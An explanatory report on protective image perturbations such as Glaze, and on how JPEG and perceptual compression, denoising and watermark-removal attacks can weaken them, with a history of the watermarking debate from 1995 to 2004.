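# Imperceptibility as a weakness of protective perturbations

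## What protective perturbations are and why their invisibility is questioned

A protective perturbation, or cloak, is a small, computed change to an image or a sound recording. The owner adds it before publishing the file so that AI models misread the content but people notice no difference. Artists use cloaks against image generators that copy their style, and researchers have built similar tools for portraits, for audio and for photographs that might end up in training data.

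All of these tools rely on changes to an image that affect models but that people don't notice. Their invisibility may make these changes vulnerable to compression formats such as JPEG, which save space by discarding detail that people are unlikely to notice. If ordinary compression removes the protection, the owner has an unprotected picture online and believes it is safe.

The best-known cloaking tool for artists is Glaze, which a group at the University of Chicago released in March 2023. The first work shown publicly under its protection was *Musa Victoriosa*, a painting by the illustrator and concept artist Karla Ortiz. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) describe in *Glaze* how an artist runs the program on her own computer. It makes a copy of her picture in another style, such as that of a Van Gogh oil painting, then adjusts the pixels of the original until an image model's internal description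 of it resembles that of the copy. A penalty keeps the visible change small, so the adjusted file she posts still looks like her painting to a visitor. An imitator can download about twenty of her pictures and train an existing generator further on them in less than twenty minutes on a cheap graphics card. If she has cloaked those pictures, the generator should learn the wrong style.

Scientific American reported that the artist Zakuga runs each piece through Nightshade, a companion tool meant to disrupt the training of generators, and then through Glaze. A single image can take hours, the changes are sometimes noticeable, and neither tool protects a picture that a scraper has already collected. Artists accept this because the alternative is to stop showing their work. Of the artists Shan and colleagues surveyed, over 95% posted their art online, and about half of those had cut back or expected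 to. Copying was still a problem in 2026, when CNN's *Artists are quitting Instagram and Facebook* reported that the British watercolour artist Matty Burnham had found an account that made AI versions of his paintings and listed them for sale on fake profiles.

### The perturbation and its budget

To a computer, a picture is a long list of numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. Call that list x. The published picture is

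x′ = x + δ

where δ, the perturbation, is a list of the same length that holds the change to each number. The protector looks for the δ that does the most damage within a limit:

maximise L(F(x + δ)) subject to d(x, x + δ) ≤ ε

Here F is the model that the protector wants to mislead, L measures its error, and d measures how far the picture has moved from the original. The limit ε is the perturbation budget. A program usually solves the problem in small steps. At each step, it works out which way to change each pixel value to raise the error, makes a small change in that direction, and brings the result back within the budget if necessary. Glaze uses a variant that steers the model towards a chosen wrong answer.

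The protector seldom has access to F itself. An illustrator, for example, does not know which generator an imitator will use next year. The program therefore computes δ against a surrogate model, a stand-in that the protector does have, in the hope that the effect carries over. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a perturbation computed on one model frequently deceives another trained independently. This is not guaranteed, however, and *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) starts from the mismatch between the two sides' models. The protector may optimise against one version of Stable Diffusion, while the other side can clean and edit the picture with a different model.

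Researchers commonly set the budget in one of three ways. The simplest is to cap the change to any single colour value, so that a budget of 8/255 lets no value move by more than 8 steps out of 255. The second is to cap the total squared change, which allows a few large changes if the rest are tiny. The third is to cap a perceptual distance, a score meant to track how different two pictures look to people. The usual choice is LPIPS, which compares an image-recognition network's internal activations on the two pictures, using weights fitted to human judgements, as *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes.

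None of these is the same as invisibility. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tested the pixel measures directly. Participants looked at a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and strengthened a change to it step by step until they could just see the change. Psychologists call that point the just noticeable difference, the smallest change that an observer detects under stated conditions. The analysis covers the 42 of 68 participants who passed the attention checks.

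The largest change is not a reliable measure of visibility, because different patterns on the same photograph become visible at different values. On the cat, the median participant noticed a change to a small rectangle at 35 steps, and a change to a much larger square at only 12. Total squared change is not reliable either. On the macaw, participants noticed a pattern computed to fool a classifier at about a quarter of the distance (the square root of the total) they needed to notice a change that nudged dark values up and bright values down across the whole picture. Location also mattered, and a formula that only adds up pixel changes does not account for it. When two patterns each altered 288 red values on the cat, people saw the one around the eyes at 37 steps and the one scattered at random at 62.

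In the panda results, the median participant noticed one standard adversarial pattern when the changes totalled about 1.07 million steps, or an average of four steps for each of the picture's 268,203 colour values. The common budget of 8/255 allows twice that. However, the participants could go back to the original and compare, which a visitor to an illustrator's portfolio cannot do.

Pixel distance can also overstate how visible a change is. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of a slight rotation, which people hardly notice but which produces a very large pixel distance.

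LPIPS should do better, since its designers fitted it to human judgements, but it is still the output of a neural network. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) shows that changes too faint for people to see can reverse such a metric's results. Metrics used to measure cloaks can therefore be fooled in the same way as the models that cloaks target.

The visibility of a perturbation also depends on the image. In *IPV-Bench* (2026), with the budget held fixed, the average LPIPS score was 0.17 on artworks and 0.27 on natural scenes. Dense texture hides a perturbation, while open skies or smooth skin expose it. The Glaze website warns of the same problem on flat colours and smooth backgrounds, which are common in cartoons. Visibility also varies between methods. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (2026) limits every method to 12/255 in its experiments,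 but its own method needed a weaker setting to be as inconspicuous as its rivals.

### What protectors want

Tools such as Fawkes and LowKey are meant to hide faces from recognition. They alter a photograph so that a recogniser's description of the face shifts towards somebody else's, and a service that indexes the photograph fails to link it to the right person.

Other protective perturbations are meant to make pictures useless as training data, so that a model trained on them does badly on ordinary pictures. Researchers call the protected pictures "unlearnable examples" and sometimes, confusingly, call the methods "data availability attacks". The formula above needs care here, because the protector wants to raise the model's error on clean pictures after training, and some methods do this with noise that *lowers* the error during training. The noise gives the model an easy pattern to learn,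 so it learns little about the pictures' content.

A third group aims to stop generators from imitating a style or editing a photograph. This is harder than hiding a face, because a recogniser keeps mainly what identifies a person, while a generator must also keep objects, colours and layout to rebuild the whole picture. Shan and colleagues found that Fawkes and LowKey performed poorly against style imitation even with highly visible cloaks. They therefore used the whole perturbation budget on style, which is why Glaze makes the restyled copy first.

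The literature uses "attack" and "defence" in opposite senses, so two papers about the same act can seem to be about different ones. In research on adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model), the attacker adds the perturbation and the defender cleans the input. Zhang and colleagues reverse this and call the owner of the picture the protector. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, call the person who removes the perturbation the attacker. Purification, which tries to return a perturbed input to a clean state, can therefore be either a defence or an attack. Researchers developed it to make classifiers safer, but *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) lists it among the ways to get around an artist's protective perturbation.

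This report uses the neutral terms protector, for the person or tool that adds the perturbation, and remover, for anyone who processes protected material in a way that undoes it. A remover may intend no harm, as when a social network recompresses every upload. The protector has to choose the perturbation before the picture goes online and cannot change copies that others have saved, while a remover can wait for better tools.

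### The removal argument

The case against invisible protection is older than cloaks. It comes from work on watermarks, hidden marks that identify an image's owner or show whether somebody has altered it. *Strict Authentication Watermarking with JPEG Compression (SAW-JPEG) for Medical Images* (2011) argues that watermarking is meant to store information where people cannot see it, which is what compression is meant to discard, so an optimal compressor would immediately remove the watermark. The same reasoning suggests that an optimal perceptual codec, a compressor that uses a model of sight or hearing to decide what to discard, would remove an imperceptible protective perturbation.

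1. The perturbed picture x′ looks the same as the original x.
2. An ideal perceptual codec gives pictures that look the same the same code, so x and x′ share one code.
3. Decoding that code therefore returns a picture that no longer depends on δ.
4. The decoded picture looks like the original, so the remover has lost nothing of value.

If the steps hold, the remover needs no copy of the original and no knowledge of the surrogate model or the cloaking method. The conclusion covers every δ that people cannot see, however the protector chose it. The Glaze website compares its cloak to ultraviolet light, because models can detect it and people cannot. In that comparison, an ideal codec would discard the cloak, as a camera that records no ultraviolet would.

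Each step has a weak point.

Step 1 is about what people see, but a budget only limits a numerical measure of the change. A cloak can therefore stay within its budget and still be visible, in which case a faithful codec should preserve it. Such a cloak escapes the argument by giving up some invisibility, and some artists would accept that. When Shan and colleagues showed artists cloaked pictures, more than 92% were willing to post them at an LPIPS budget of 0.05, and 32.8% were still willing at 0.2, where the cloak is plainly visible. Watermark designers have done the same to help their marks survive compression. *Robust Spatial-spread Deep Neural Image Watermarking* (2020) subtly alters the part of the picture that people perceive.

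Step 2 describes a codec that nobody has. The 2011 watermarking paper notes that existing compressors fall short of the optimum and that robust marks rely on this shortfall. Such a codec also faces a problem in principle, because changes that are each invisible can add up to a visible one. Nobody notices if a picture is brightened by one step, but everybody notices after forty. A codec that gave the same code to every indistinguishable pair would have to give the same code to the dim picture and the bright one. Any useful codec must therefore give different codes to some pictures that look identical. A protector who knows the codec could aim for a boundary between codes, though it is unclear whether the small difference that survives would still mislead a model.

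Step 3 follows from step 2 only if the two codes are exactly equal. A real codec may shrink δ without erasing it, and the effect of what remains depends on the model. A face recogniser outputs yes or no, so a weakened cloak often doesn't change its answer. Shan and colleagues argue that a generator is different because its output varies continuously, so any remaining shift in the description of a style shows up in the pictures it makes. They report that artists still judged the protection successful in more than 87% of ratings after the imitator had compressed the cloaked pictures as JPEGs or added noise. *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, however, cites work in which JPEG compression bypassed protections by weakening their fine-grained patterns.

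Step 4 assumes that the remover wants a picture that looks like the original. An imitator may want more than that, because generators trained on heavily compressed art produce pictures that look heavily compressed, and the artists in the Glaze study counted a poor imitation as a success for the protection. But an imitator who only wants a style doesn't need any particular painting and can accept a cleaned version in which a hand or a background has changed. Such a remover can process the picture far more roughly than any codec that tries to be faithful. Pleimling and colleagues, who remove cloaks with ordinary image generators, report that stronger processing destroys more of the perturbation but may also alter the face. An altered face is a serious problem for someone who wants to edit a photograph of a particular person, but it matters little to someone copying brushwork.

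## How perceptual coding decides what people will not notice

The removal argument depends on a codec that gives the same code to any two pictures that look alike. Nobody has built one, but *Signal Compression Based on Models of Human Perception* (Jayant, Johnston and Safranek, 1993) describes what it would have to do. At every point in a picture or sound, the codec's errors should be exactly as large as the just noticeable difference, because people notice larger errors, and making them smaller uses bits on detail that nobody perceives. The bit rate at which the errors match this threshold is the perceptual entropy, the lowest rate at which a codec can compress a signal without any perceived loss.

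A codec can save space by describing repetition more briefly, which loses nothing, or by permanently discarding detail that people do not perceive. How much of a protective perturbation survives this discarding depends on how well the codec's designers measured what people can see and hear, and on how closely the codec follows those measurements.

### What the eye misses

Image codecs discard mostly fine detail, and experiments with striped patterns provide the justification. In *Application of Fourier Analysis to the Visibility of Gratings*, Campbell and Robson (1968) displayed rows of light and dark bars on a screen and adjusted the contrast until they could barely see the bars. They defined contrast as the difference between the brightest and darkest luminance, divided by twice the average luminance. Contrast sensitivity is one divided by the lowest contrast a person can detect.

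The fineness of the bars is measured in cycles per degree, the number of pairs of light and dark bars within one degree of the field of view, which is about the width of a little finger at arm's length. In a window two degrees wide, sensitivity peaked at 4 cycles per degree and fell quickly for finer bars. It also fell for coarser bars, partly because the window had room for only a few of them. The two authors were the only subjects, though their results agreed closely.

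The same experiments showed that the eye handles coarse and fine patterns largely separately. A grating with sharp-edged bars is the sum of a main component, which is a smooth grating with the same spacing and 4/π (about 1.27) times the contrast, and a series of weaker, finer smooth gratings. If only the main component matters for detection, people should be about 1.27 times as sensitive to the sharp-edged grating as to a smooth one. Campbell and Robson measured a ratio of 1.28 for all but the coarsest bars. Observers could not tell the two gratings apart until the next component, three times as fine, reached its own threshold. At 8 cycles per degree, this required about forty times the contrast needed to see the bars. A codec can therefore split a picture into patterns of different fineness and choose a tolerable error for each.

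Jayant and colleagues described how to measure those errors for a codec that splits pictures into 16 frequency bands. A viewer sat at a distance of six times the picture's height and looked at a square of noise from one band on a plain mid-grey background. The just noticeable noise level was 0.25 on the 0–255 scale in the coarsest band and 11 in the finest. Noise was easiest to see against mid-grey and harder against very dark or very bright backgrounds.

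Dense texture hides a perturbation better than open sky does because of masking, in which one part of a signal makes another harder to perceive. Masking is strongest when the two parts have the same fineness and orientation and are in the same place.

People are also less sensitive to errors in colour than in brightness, so a codec can store colour at lower resolution and round it more coarsely. Jayant and colleagues report that a low-bit-rate video system may use as little as 10 to 25% of its bits for colour.

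All of these thresholds assume a viewing distance. Watson, Solomon and colleagues, in *DCT Basis Function Visibility*, measured theirs at 16, 32 and 64 pixels per degree. At 32 pixels per degree, the finest pattern a screen can show, alternating light and dark pixels, has 16 cycles per degree. Doubling the viewing distance raises this to 32, while zooming in on an illustration makes the pattern coarser and easier to see.

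### What the ear misses

The threshold in quiet is the level of the faintest sound a person can hear when nothing else is playing. It is higher for very low and very high pitches, and other sounds raise it further. To predict by how much, engineers divide the audible range into about 25 critical bands, which are roughly the ranges of pitch that the inner ear processes together. The lowest bands are 100 Hz wide and the highest are several thousand Hz wide.

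Within a band, what hides what depends on the kind of sound. Jayant and colleagues give the rule for a steady tone hiding noise as

noise level = tone level − 14.5 − B decibels

where B is the number of the band. In band 9, around 1,000 Hz, the noise must be 23.5 decibels weaker than the tone, which is less than a two-hundredth of its power. Noise is much better at hiding a tone. The tone needs to be only 3 to 6 decibels weaker, or between half and a quarter of the power. Masking also spreads to neighbouring bands, further towards higher pitches than lower ones, and it extends in time. A loud sound hides faint sounds that come just after it and, for a shorter period, those that come just before.

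The savings are large because the codec can put its errors where the music hides them. In one recording of an unaccompanied male choir, the music sounded perfect with errors only 13 decibels below it, a twentieth of its power, because the codec had shaped them to fit under the masking threshold. White noise, which is spread evenly over all pitches, was audible in the same recording at 60 decibels below the music, a millionth of its power. The total size of a change is therefore a poor guide to whether people will hear it, just as pixel distance is a poor guide to whether they will see it.

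*Transform Coding of Audio Signals Using Perceptual Noise Criteria* (Johnston, 1988) describes a coder that computes a masking curve from the sound itself and uses it to decide how much error to allow at each pitch. MP3, the third layer of the MPEG-1 audio standard, works on the same principle. The encoder splits each short slice of sound into 32 bands, then divides those more finely. A psychoacoustic model, which predicts what people will hear, estimates how much error the slice can hide at each pitch. The encoder rounds the sound as coarsely as that estimate allows and counts the bits. If there are too many, it allows larger errors and tries again.

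When a drumbeat follows silence, rounding errors spread over the whole slice of audio and can become audible as a hiss before the beat, so encoders switch to shorter slices there. According to Jayant and colleagues, audio codecs of the time reached CD quality at 128 kilobits per second for each channel, compared with 706 on the disc.

An inaudible perturbation in speech is vulnerable to such a codec. The encoder recalculates the threshold for every slice and lets its own errors rise to about the level below which the perturbation is inaudible. Researchers later used a hearing model in this way to filter altered speech.

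### How JPEG compresses a picture

JPEG, the compression standard for photographs, does not model what viewers will notice in each part of a picture. A JPEG program first converts the red, green and blue values into one brightness channel and two colour channels. The usual formula for brightness is 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue. Most programs then reduce the resolution of the colour channels, often by averaging neighbouring pixels, which discards fine changes of colour.

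The program cuts each channel into blocks of 8×8 pixels and subtracts 128 from every value. It then applies the discrete cosine transform, or DCT, which rewrites the 64 pixel values as amounts of 64 fixed wave patterns. Wallace (1992), in *The JPEG Still Picture Compression Standard*, gives the formula:

F(u,v) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σ f(x,y) cos[(2x+1)uπ/16] cos[(2y+1)vπ/16]

The sum runs over all the pixels. Here f(x,y) is the value at column x and row y, and u and v, which range from 0 to 7, set how quickly the pattern varies across and down. C is 1/√2 when its argument is 0, and 1 otherwise. The coefficient F(u,v) is the amount of one pattern in the block. F(0,0) measures the block's average brightness, and F(7,7) measures the finest pattern, which alternates in both directions. So far the program has lost nothing within the block, because the reverse transform recovers the pixels.

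The loss comes from quantisation. The program divides each coefficient by a step size Q(u,v) from a table and rounds the answer to a whole number. The decoder multiplies the whole number by the same step:

stored number = round(F / Q)
restored coefficient = stored number × Q

Any coefficient smaller than half a step becomes zero. A final stage packs the whole numbers into fewer bits without further loss.

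Wallace worked through the compression of a block from a real photograph, with pixel values between 139 and 163. The average-brightness coefficient was 235.6 and its quantization step was 16, so the encoder stored 15 and the decoder restored 240. Only six of the 64 stored numbers were nonzero, and the block shrank from 512 bits to 31. No pixel in the restored block differed from the original by more than 5. In an ordinary smooth block, JPEG changes pixels by about as much as researchers allow protective perturbations to change them.

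The example step sizes in ISO/IEC's *Examples and guidelines* (1993), an annex to the JPEG standard, are loosely based on visibility thresholds that the designers found by experiment. The steps in the brightness table range from 10, for a coarse pattern, to 121, for one of the finest. In the colour table, 51 of the 64 steps are 99. According to the annex, halving the steps usually makes the decoded image nearly indistinguishable from the source.

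The JPEG quality setting is a software convention. In the widely used libjpeg library, quality 50 means the printed table, quality 75 halves its steps and quality 90 divides them by five, with some rounding. Watson observed in *Visually optimal DCT quantization matrices for individual images* that multiplying the whole table by one number does not guarantee the best-looking picture at a given file size.

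Watson's model gives a better standard for judging these steps. For each DCT pattern it starts from a threshold, the smallest coefficient that a person can see on a plain background. The largest rounding error is half a step, so a step of twice the threshold keeps each error just invisible. Pak (2013), in *Image Data Compression*, lists thresholds from about 1 for coarse patterns to 21.15 for the finest. By that standard, the printed table is much too coarse for plain grey areas, because its step for average brightness is 16, while twice the threshold is 2.8. The steps at quality 90 come close to the standard for most patterns.

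The model then adjusts the thresholds to the picture, raising them for brighter blocks and for coefficients that are already large. It also combines the errors, because many errors that would be invisible alone can be visible together. With the combining rule that Pak gives (raise each error to the fourth power, add them up and take the fourth root), 64 errors of half a threshold each amount to about 1.4 thresholds, so a perturbation made up of them can be visible.

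### Eight grey levels in one block

A protector with a budget of 8/255 may change every pixel in a block by up to 8 levels. JPEG has very different effects on three such changes to the brightness of a plain mid-grey block, where every coefficient starts at zero.

The simplest change is to add 8 to every pixel. This changes only the average-brightness coefficient, which rises by ¼ × ½ × 64 × 8 = 64. At quality 50 the step is 16, so the rise is exactly four steps and rounding preserves all of it. This holds whatever the block contains, since adding four steps to any number raises its rounded value by four.

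Suppose instead that the protector adds or subtracts 8 at random for each pixel. The total squared change is the same, but the DCT spreads it evenly over the 64 coefficients, at about 8 each. At quality 50, the quantization step is 49 or more for 39 of the patterns, so their coefficients are rounded to zero unless they exceed 24, which they almost never do. On average, about six coefficients remain nonzero, and all or nearly all of them belong to coarser patterns.

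The last change puts the signs in a checkerboard, which matches the signs of the finest DCT pattern. The coefficient for that pattern is then

¼ × 8 × 5.126² ≈ 52.5

where 5.126 is the sum of the sizes of the eight cosine values along one row. The step at quality 50 is 99, and 52.5 is just over half of it, so the program rounds up to one whole step. The decoder restores 99, nearly double what the protector put in, and pixels in the middle of the block now differ from the original by almost 24 levels. With a budget of 7 the coefficient would have been 46, and the checkerboard would have vanished.

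| Change to a plain grey block | Coefficient before compression | Quality 50 | Quality 75 | Quality 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 added to every pixel | 64 | 64 | 64 | 63 |
| Checkerboard of +8 and −8 | 52.5 | 99 | 50 | 60 |
| Random +8 and −8 | about 8 in each of 64 | about 6 of 64 survive | about 14 survive | about 33 survive |

Random noise survives compression less well in colour. If the protector picks the signs separately for red, green and blue, the changes partly cancel in the brightness channel, where the typical coefficient drops from 8 to about 5.3. The rest of the change goes into the colour channels, which have lower resolution and mostly coarse quantization steps.

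On plain grey, however, some of what JPEG keeps is visible anyway. The checkerboard's coefficient is about two and a half times Watson's threshold for that pattern, so even an ideal codec should preserve it. It would be invisible in a textured block. Watson's masking rule puts the threshold for a pattern that already has coefficient c at

c^0.7 × t^0.3

where t is the threshold on a plain background. For the finest pattern, this rises to 52.5 when c is about 78.

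Adding the checkerboard to such a block moves the coefficient from 78 to 130.5. At quality 50, both values round to 99, so compression removes the change completely. If the protector reverses the checkerboard, the coefficient falls to 25.5 and rounds to 0 instead of 99, so compression again nearly doubles the change. Watson's model rates both versions as equally hard to see, and they differ only in where the coefficient falls relative to a rounding point.

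Weak noise can also survive rounding by chance. In a textured block, the original coefficients may lie anywhere between two rounding thresholds, so with a rounding step of 100, a change of 8 pushes a coefficient across a threshold about 8% of the time. The rounded value then changes by a full step.

Real codecs therefore remove some invisible changes and keep others, sometimes enlarging them. One cause is that JPEG's quantization steps suit typical pictures and viewing conditions. Wallace writes that each step should ideally equal the just noticeable difference, but that this depends on the picture, the display and the viewing distance. The program writing the file usually knows little about how people will view it. People also differ in what they can see. Jayant and colleagues set their thresholds to cover 95% of viewers, so the codec preserves some detail that most people would miss.

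Everyday quality settings add to this margin. A photographer who chooses quality 90 wants the whole picture to look right, including the sky. *Perceptual Watermarks for Digital Images and Video* (Wolfgang, Podilchuk and Delp, 2007) explains that an encoder aiming for no visible loss must set its quantization steps for the most sensitive part of the picture. JPEG uses a single quantization table for all the blocks in a channel, so textured areas get the same fine steps as smooth ones, although the eye would tolerate more error there. JPEG therefore preserves the most unnecessary detail in textured areas such as brushwork, where a cloak can be hidden.

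Jayant and colleagues modified a JPEG encoder to set every coefficient below a locally calculated visibility threshold to zero before the normal rounding. The files remained ordinary JPEGs, but typical colour pictures needed 10 to 45% fewer bits to reach the point where people saw no loss. In one example, the file went from 2.1 bits per pixel to 1.6. Someone trying to remove a perturbation can choose an encoder like this, which is closer to the ideal codec than the standard one. However, it zeroes only coefficients whose total value is small. If a perturbation slightly shifts a large coefficient, that coefficient still goes through the normal rounding, which may or may not remove the shift.

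JPEG also processes each block separately, which codecs based on neural networks need not do. If a protector makes one block of a plain wall 8 levels brighter, the change is about 46 times Watson's threshold, and anyone can see the square. If the whole picture becomes 8 levels brighter, someone without the original is unlikely to notice. JPEG stores the same shift of 64 in every affected block in both cases, because it rounds each block the same way whether or not the neighbouring blocks have changed.

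## The watermarking dispute, 1995 to 2004

Record companies and film studios worried about the removal of invisible changes long before illustrators did. They feared that digital technology would let anyone make unlimited perfect copies, and they wanted hidden marks that would identify an owner or restrict copying. *Attacks on Copyright Marking Systems* (Petitcolas, Anderson and Kuhn, 1998) lists the requirements of the record industry's international federation. The mark must not affect the sound. A detector should still read 20 bits per second from it after MPEG compression, added noise, a 10% change of speed and two conversions to analogue and back. Nobody should be able to remove it by any other means without making the recording unusable.

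The simplest schemes wrote the mark into the last binary digits of each pixel or sound sample. People usually cannot tell when the lower four of a pixel's eight digits change, so pictures can hold a lot of hidden data. But ordinary filtering scrambles those digits, and a pirate can overwrite them without visibly harming the picture.

### Marks in the parts that matter

In the mid-1990s, Cox, Kilian, Leighton and Shamoon proposed putting invisible watermarks in a signal's perceptually significant components, the parts that contribute most to what people see or hear. This seems counterintuitive for an invisible mark, but compressors discard the insignificant parts, and anyone else can remove them too. A patent on the method, *Secure spread spectrum watermarking for multimedia data*, gives the example of a mark in a picture's finest patterns, where light smoothing removes it with little damage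 to the picture.

The difficulty is to change conspicuous components without anyone noticing. The four researchers borrowed a solution from radio engineering called spread spectrum, in which a sender spreads a signal over so many frequencies that very little of it sits at any one of them. Their program applies the DCT to a picture, selects perhaps the 1,000 largest coefficients, leaves out the average brightness, and changes each one slightly:

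v′ = v(1 + αx)

Here v is the coefficient, x is a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and α is about 0.1, so a typical coefficient changes by up to a tenth. The owner keeps the list of random numbers secret.

To test a suspect copy, the owner compares its coefficients with those of the original, recovers a damaged version x* of each random number, and computes

score = Σ x*x / √(Σ x*²)

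An unrelated list scores about 0, give or take 1, and exceeds 6 about once in a billion tries. An undamaged copy scores about √1000, or 32. If processing adds an error to each recovered number that is typically five times as large as the number itself, no single coefficient is useful to the owner, but the score still averages 1000/√26000, or about 6.2. According to the patent, the mark survived JPEG compression at quality 5. A rival method, which altered patterns of medium fineness, survived only to about quality 50.

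Under the masking rule from the previous section, the smallest visible change to a coefficient grows with the coefficient, while JPEG's rounding step stays the same, so an invisible change to a large coefficient can survive JPEG. For example, if a coarse pattern has a coefficient of 500 in one block and a threshold of 1 on a plain background, Watson's rule puts the smallest visible change at 500^0.7, or about 77. A 10% mark changes the coefficient by 50, which is too little to see. JPEG's step for a coarse pattern at quality 50 can be as small as 10, so the mark spans five steps and survives rounding.

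An ideal codec would use a step of about 155 here, twice the smallest visible change, and would erase a mark of 50 about two times in three. Placing a mark in significant components therefore lets it survive the codecs people use, but the argument that an ideal codec would remove it still stands.

### How much room a codec leaves

Campisi, Kundur and colleagues (2002) make the removal argument about hidden data in *Compressive Data Hiding* and explain why it does not fully hold in practice. Codecs need a workable structure and rely on incomplete models of perception, so they leave a little room for such data.

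*Implications for high capacity data hiding in the presence of lossy compression* gives an upper limit on the data that can be hidden in an image and survive compression, for methods in which the image itself does not interfere with reading the mark. If the mark is embedded in the same transform that the codec uses, it can carry at most as many bits as the codec wastes.

For the coefficient of 500, viewers cannot distinguish values within a range of about 155, but JPEG with a step of 10 distinguishes about 15 values within it. JPEG therefore uses log₂ 15.5, or roughly 4 bits, to record differences that nobody can see. A hider can choose freely among those 15 values, which sets the ceiling at about 4 bits. If JPEG used a step of 155, it would save those bits, and the hider could no longer use them.

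Campisi and colleagues used the wasted room to hide a picture's colour in its own brightness channel. In a picture of 256×256 pixels, they replaced two bands of detail that viewers did not miss with 8,192 bytes of colour information, or one bit per pixel. They then compressed the result with a scheme adapted to it. The colour error was lower than JPEG's for all four test pictures, at three file sizes each. Codecs of that period evidently wasted more than a tiny amount of room.

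Ramkumar and Akansu (1998), in *Information Theoretic Bounds for Data Hiding in Compressed Images*, estimated how many bits a still picture can hide and found much more room in a suitable transform than in the pixels. Their *Theoretical capacity measures for data hiding in compressed images* (1999) compared transforms and favoured those that are bad for compression. The DCT is good for compression because it packs most of a picture into a few large coefficients, but the Hadamard transform, which packs less tightly, left more room for hidden data.

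All of this room depends on a particular codec's faults, and a remover can choose a better encoder.

### Secrecy and the game with two budgets

Defenders of watermarking also argued that the remover does not know what to remove, an argument that did not depend on bad codecs. In the spread-spectrum scheme, somebody with the list of random numbers could divide the mark out and restore the original. Without the list, the remover can only add noise. Noise as strong as the mark lowers the detection score from 32 to about 22. Lowering it to near 6 takes noise about five times as strong as the mark, which changes the largest coefficients in the picture by about half. According to the patent, this would destroy the image. The patent relies on keeping the mark's location secret, but the random numbers are the better secret because anyone can work out roughly which coefficients are largest.

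This follows Kerckhoffs' principle that a system should stay secure even when the opponent knows everything about it except the key. Petitcolas and colleagues apply this rule from cryptography to watermarks.

However, adding noise may be a poor way to attack a watermark. In *Information theoretic analysis of steganography*, O'Sullivan, Moulin and Ettinger (1998) treated information hiding as a game between a hider and an attacker, and showed that the best attacks correspond to optimal data compression. In this game, the hider may change the content only up to a limit, and the attacker may change the marked version only up to a separate limit. Moulin and O'Sullivan (2000), in *Information-theoretic analysis of information hiding*, derived formulas for the capacity, the most bits per sample that the hider can get through reliably.

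Cohen and Lapidoth, in *The Gaussian Watermarking Game*, solved the case in which the content is a series of independent random values from a bell curve. Let σ² be the variance of those values, D1 the largest mean squared change that the hider may make, and D2 the largest that the remover may make. The capacity is

C = max over A of ½ log₂[1 + (D1 − ρ²/σ²)(1/D2 − 1/A)]

with ρ = (A − σ² − D1)/2

A is the average squared value of the marked content. The hider can vary it by making the mark partly follow the content, and ρ measures how closely the mark does so. The fraction inside the logarithm is the strength of the mark relative to the remover's noise after the best attack. That attack shrinks every value slightly towards the average and adds some noise, much as an ideal compressor would.

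When both limits are small beside σ², the formula comes close to

C ≈ ½ log₂(1 + D1/D2)

If the hider and the remover are allowed equal distortion, the hider can send about half a bit per sample. The remover is allowed enough distortion to restore the original, but does not know in which direction the original lies.

If a picture's values have a standard deviation of 50 grey levels and the hider typically changes them by 4 levels, the capacity is just under half a bit per pixel against a remover who also changes values by 4 levels. Against a remover who may change them by 40 levels, it is about 0.0027 bits per pixel, or some 2,700 bits in a picture of a million pixels. The capacity reaches zero only when the remover's typical change reaches 54 levels, which is enough to replace the whole picture with plain grey.

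Cohen and Lapidoth also found that a reader without the original can recover as much as a reader who has it, even when the remover knows the whole system apart from the secret key. This result is more favourable to watermarking than one would expect from the removal argument. The two are consistent because the ideal codec in the removal argument merges every pair of pictures that look alike, while the remover in the game can merge only pictures within a fixed distance of each other.

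The figures are optimistic for several reasons. Among all sources with the same variance (and reasonably regular statistics), independent bell-curve values are the easiest to mark. Neighbouring pixels in a real picture resemble each other, which helps the remover guess the original. The limits must also hold for every file. If the remover only has to respect a limit on average, the capacity falls to zero, because the remover can wipe a few files completely and leave the rest alone, so no mark is reliable. Finally, a capacity is what the best possible code could achieve, and in a fuller 2003 paper with the same title, Moulin and O'Sullivan found that many existing systems performed far below it.

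### Denoising, bending and Herley's objection

The theory also implied a way to remove watermarks. Voloshynovskiy, Koval and colleagues (2003) describe the most damaging attack in Moulin's analysis as estimating the original content, then adding the kind of noise that an ideal compressor introduces. A remover can estimate the original by denoising, since a spread-out watermark looks like noise.

For bell-curve values, the best estimate keeps the fraction σ²/(σ² + D1) of each pixel's departure from the local average. If the mark's typical change is again 4 levels, D1 is 16. In a patch of sky where the picture varies by about 1 level, the remover keeps 1/17 of each departure and the mark almost disappears. In a textured patch that varies by 20 levels, it keeps 400/416, or 96%, and nearly all of the mark stays. A denoiser can separate the mark from the picture only where the picture is predictable.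 This supports the advice to hide marks in strong, irregular detail, but it also means that the safe areas shrink as denoisers get better at predicting pictures.

Petitcolas and colleagues noticed that many watermarks survived rotation, resizing or JPEG compression one at a time, but failed when several mild distortions were combined. Their program StirMark stretches, shears, shifts and rotates a picture by unnoticeable random amounts, bends it slightly, moves each pixel a little, and then applies moderate JPEG compression. It defeated most of the watermarking systems then on the market. They attacked audio watermarks by deleting or duplicating single samples, and could alter up to one sample in 50 of a voice recording without any audible effect.

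Such changes work because the owner computes the score by multiplying each recovered value by its matching random number and adding the results. When the values are misaligned, each is multiplied by the wrong number and the sum falls towards zero, though the mark is still there at full strength. An owner with the original can undo a plain rotation or stretch by matching a few points, as the patent suggests, but undoing a different small shift at every pixel is much harder. The game's limit D2 would forbid these distortions because they are large by pixel distance.

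*On the Need for Signal-Coherent Watermarks*, by Doërr, Dugelay and Kirovski, describes an attack that discards the marked pixels. Because pictures and music repeat themselves, a program can replace each block with a similar one from elsewhere in the same work. If the two blocks carry unrelated marks, the replacement destroys the message. Signal-coherent watermarking, the paper's remedy, gives similar blocks similar marks, so that swapping them changes little.

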